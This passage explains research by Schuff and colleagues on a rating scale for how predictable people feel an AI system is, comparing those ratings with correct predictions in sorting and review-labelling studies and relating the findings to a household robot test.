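Researchers still have reason to ask people what they think. Schuff and colleagues argue that feelings and performance are separate outcomes, and that studies need to measure both. They point to research on teaching in which students learned more from active classes than from lectures but felt that they had learned less. Test scores alone would not have revealed that feeling, which could put students off the better method. The expected rewards in *Ms. Pacman* may have a similar problem, because an owner who finds them tiresome will ignore them, while people in a study have to look at them.

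Schuff and colleagues therefore developed a scale for *perceived system predictability*, or how well people feel they can predict what a system will do. Users rate their agreement with six statements from 1 to 7, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." The scale matches a prediction test more closely than a general question about trust or satisfaction does, so its ratings are more likely to agree with performance.

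In the first of two studies, 200 people saw a made-up program sort coloured shapes into two classes. Their ratings varied with how predictable the program was, as they should. In the second, another 200 people saw a program label 20 short restaurant reviews as positive or negative, then predicted its labels for new sentences. Some saw the words that had influenced the labels, shown by highlighting or in a bar chart. For others, the researchers added random noise to the program's calculations.

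| Change | Felt predictability | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighting instead of a bar chart | Higher | No significant difference |
| Random noise in the program | No significant difference | Fewer |

The highlighting and the bar charts contained the same information, but people felt better able to predict the program with the highlighting. Noise made the program harder to predict, but people did not seem to notice. Schuff and colleagues suggest that participants relied on their own opinion of each review, which made the program's answers seem obvious. They had no opinion about how to sort coloured shapes, so they had to consider what they had seen. Predicting a household robot may be more like the review task, because most owners already have an idea of which way a sensible robot would go.

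The correlation between felt predictability and correct predictions was only 0.05, so a person's rating was almost useless for judging how well that person had predicted. In a more flexible statistical model that adjusted for trust and other ratings, people who felt more able to predict the program were somewhat better at it, and people with more trust made worse predictions. These results suggest that a precise question may be more informative than a general one, but the link between felt predictability and correct predictions appeared only after adjusting for several related ratings. The study tested a program that labels single sentences, and people may judge an agent differently after watching it act for an hour.

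Ratings are easiest to interpret when researchers collect them alongside each answer, as Towers and colleagues did. In the stairs test, researchers could ask participants after every choice how sure they were of the robot's next route. Suppose people who had read "The short route passes the stairs" were just as sure in the houses with two staircases, where they closed the only gate and the robot still took the long way. The manufacturer would know that the sentence had left them confident about a change that could not work.
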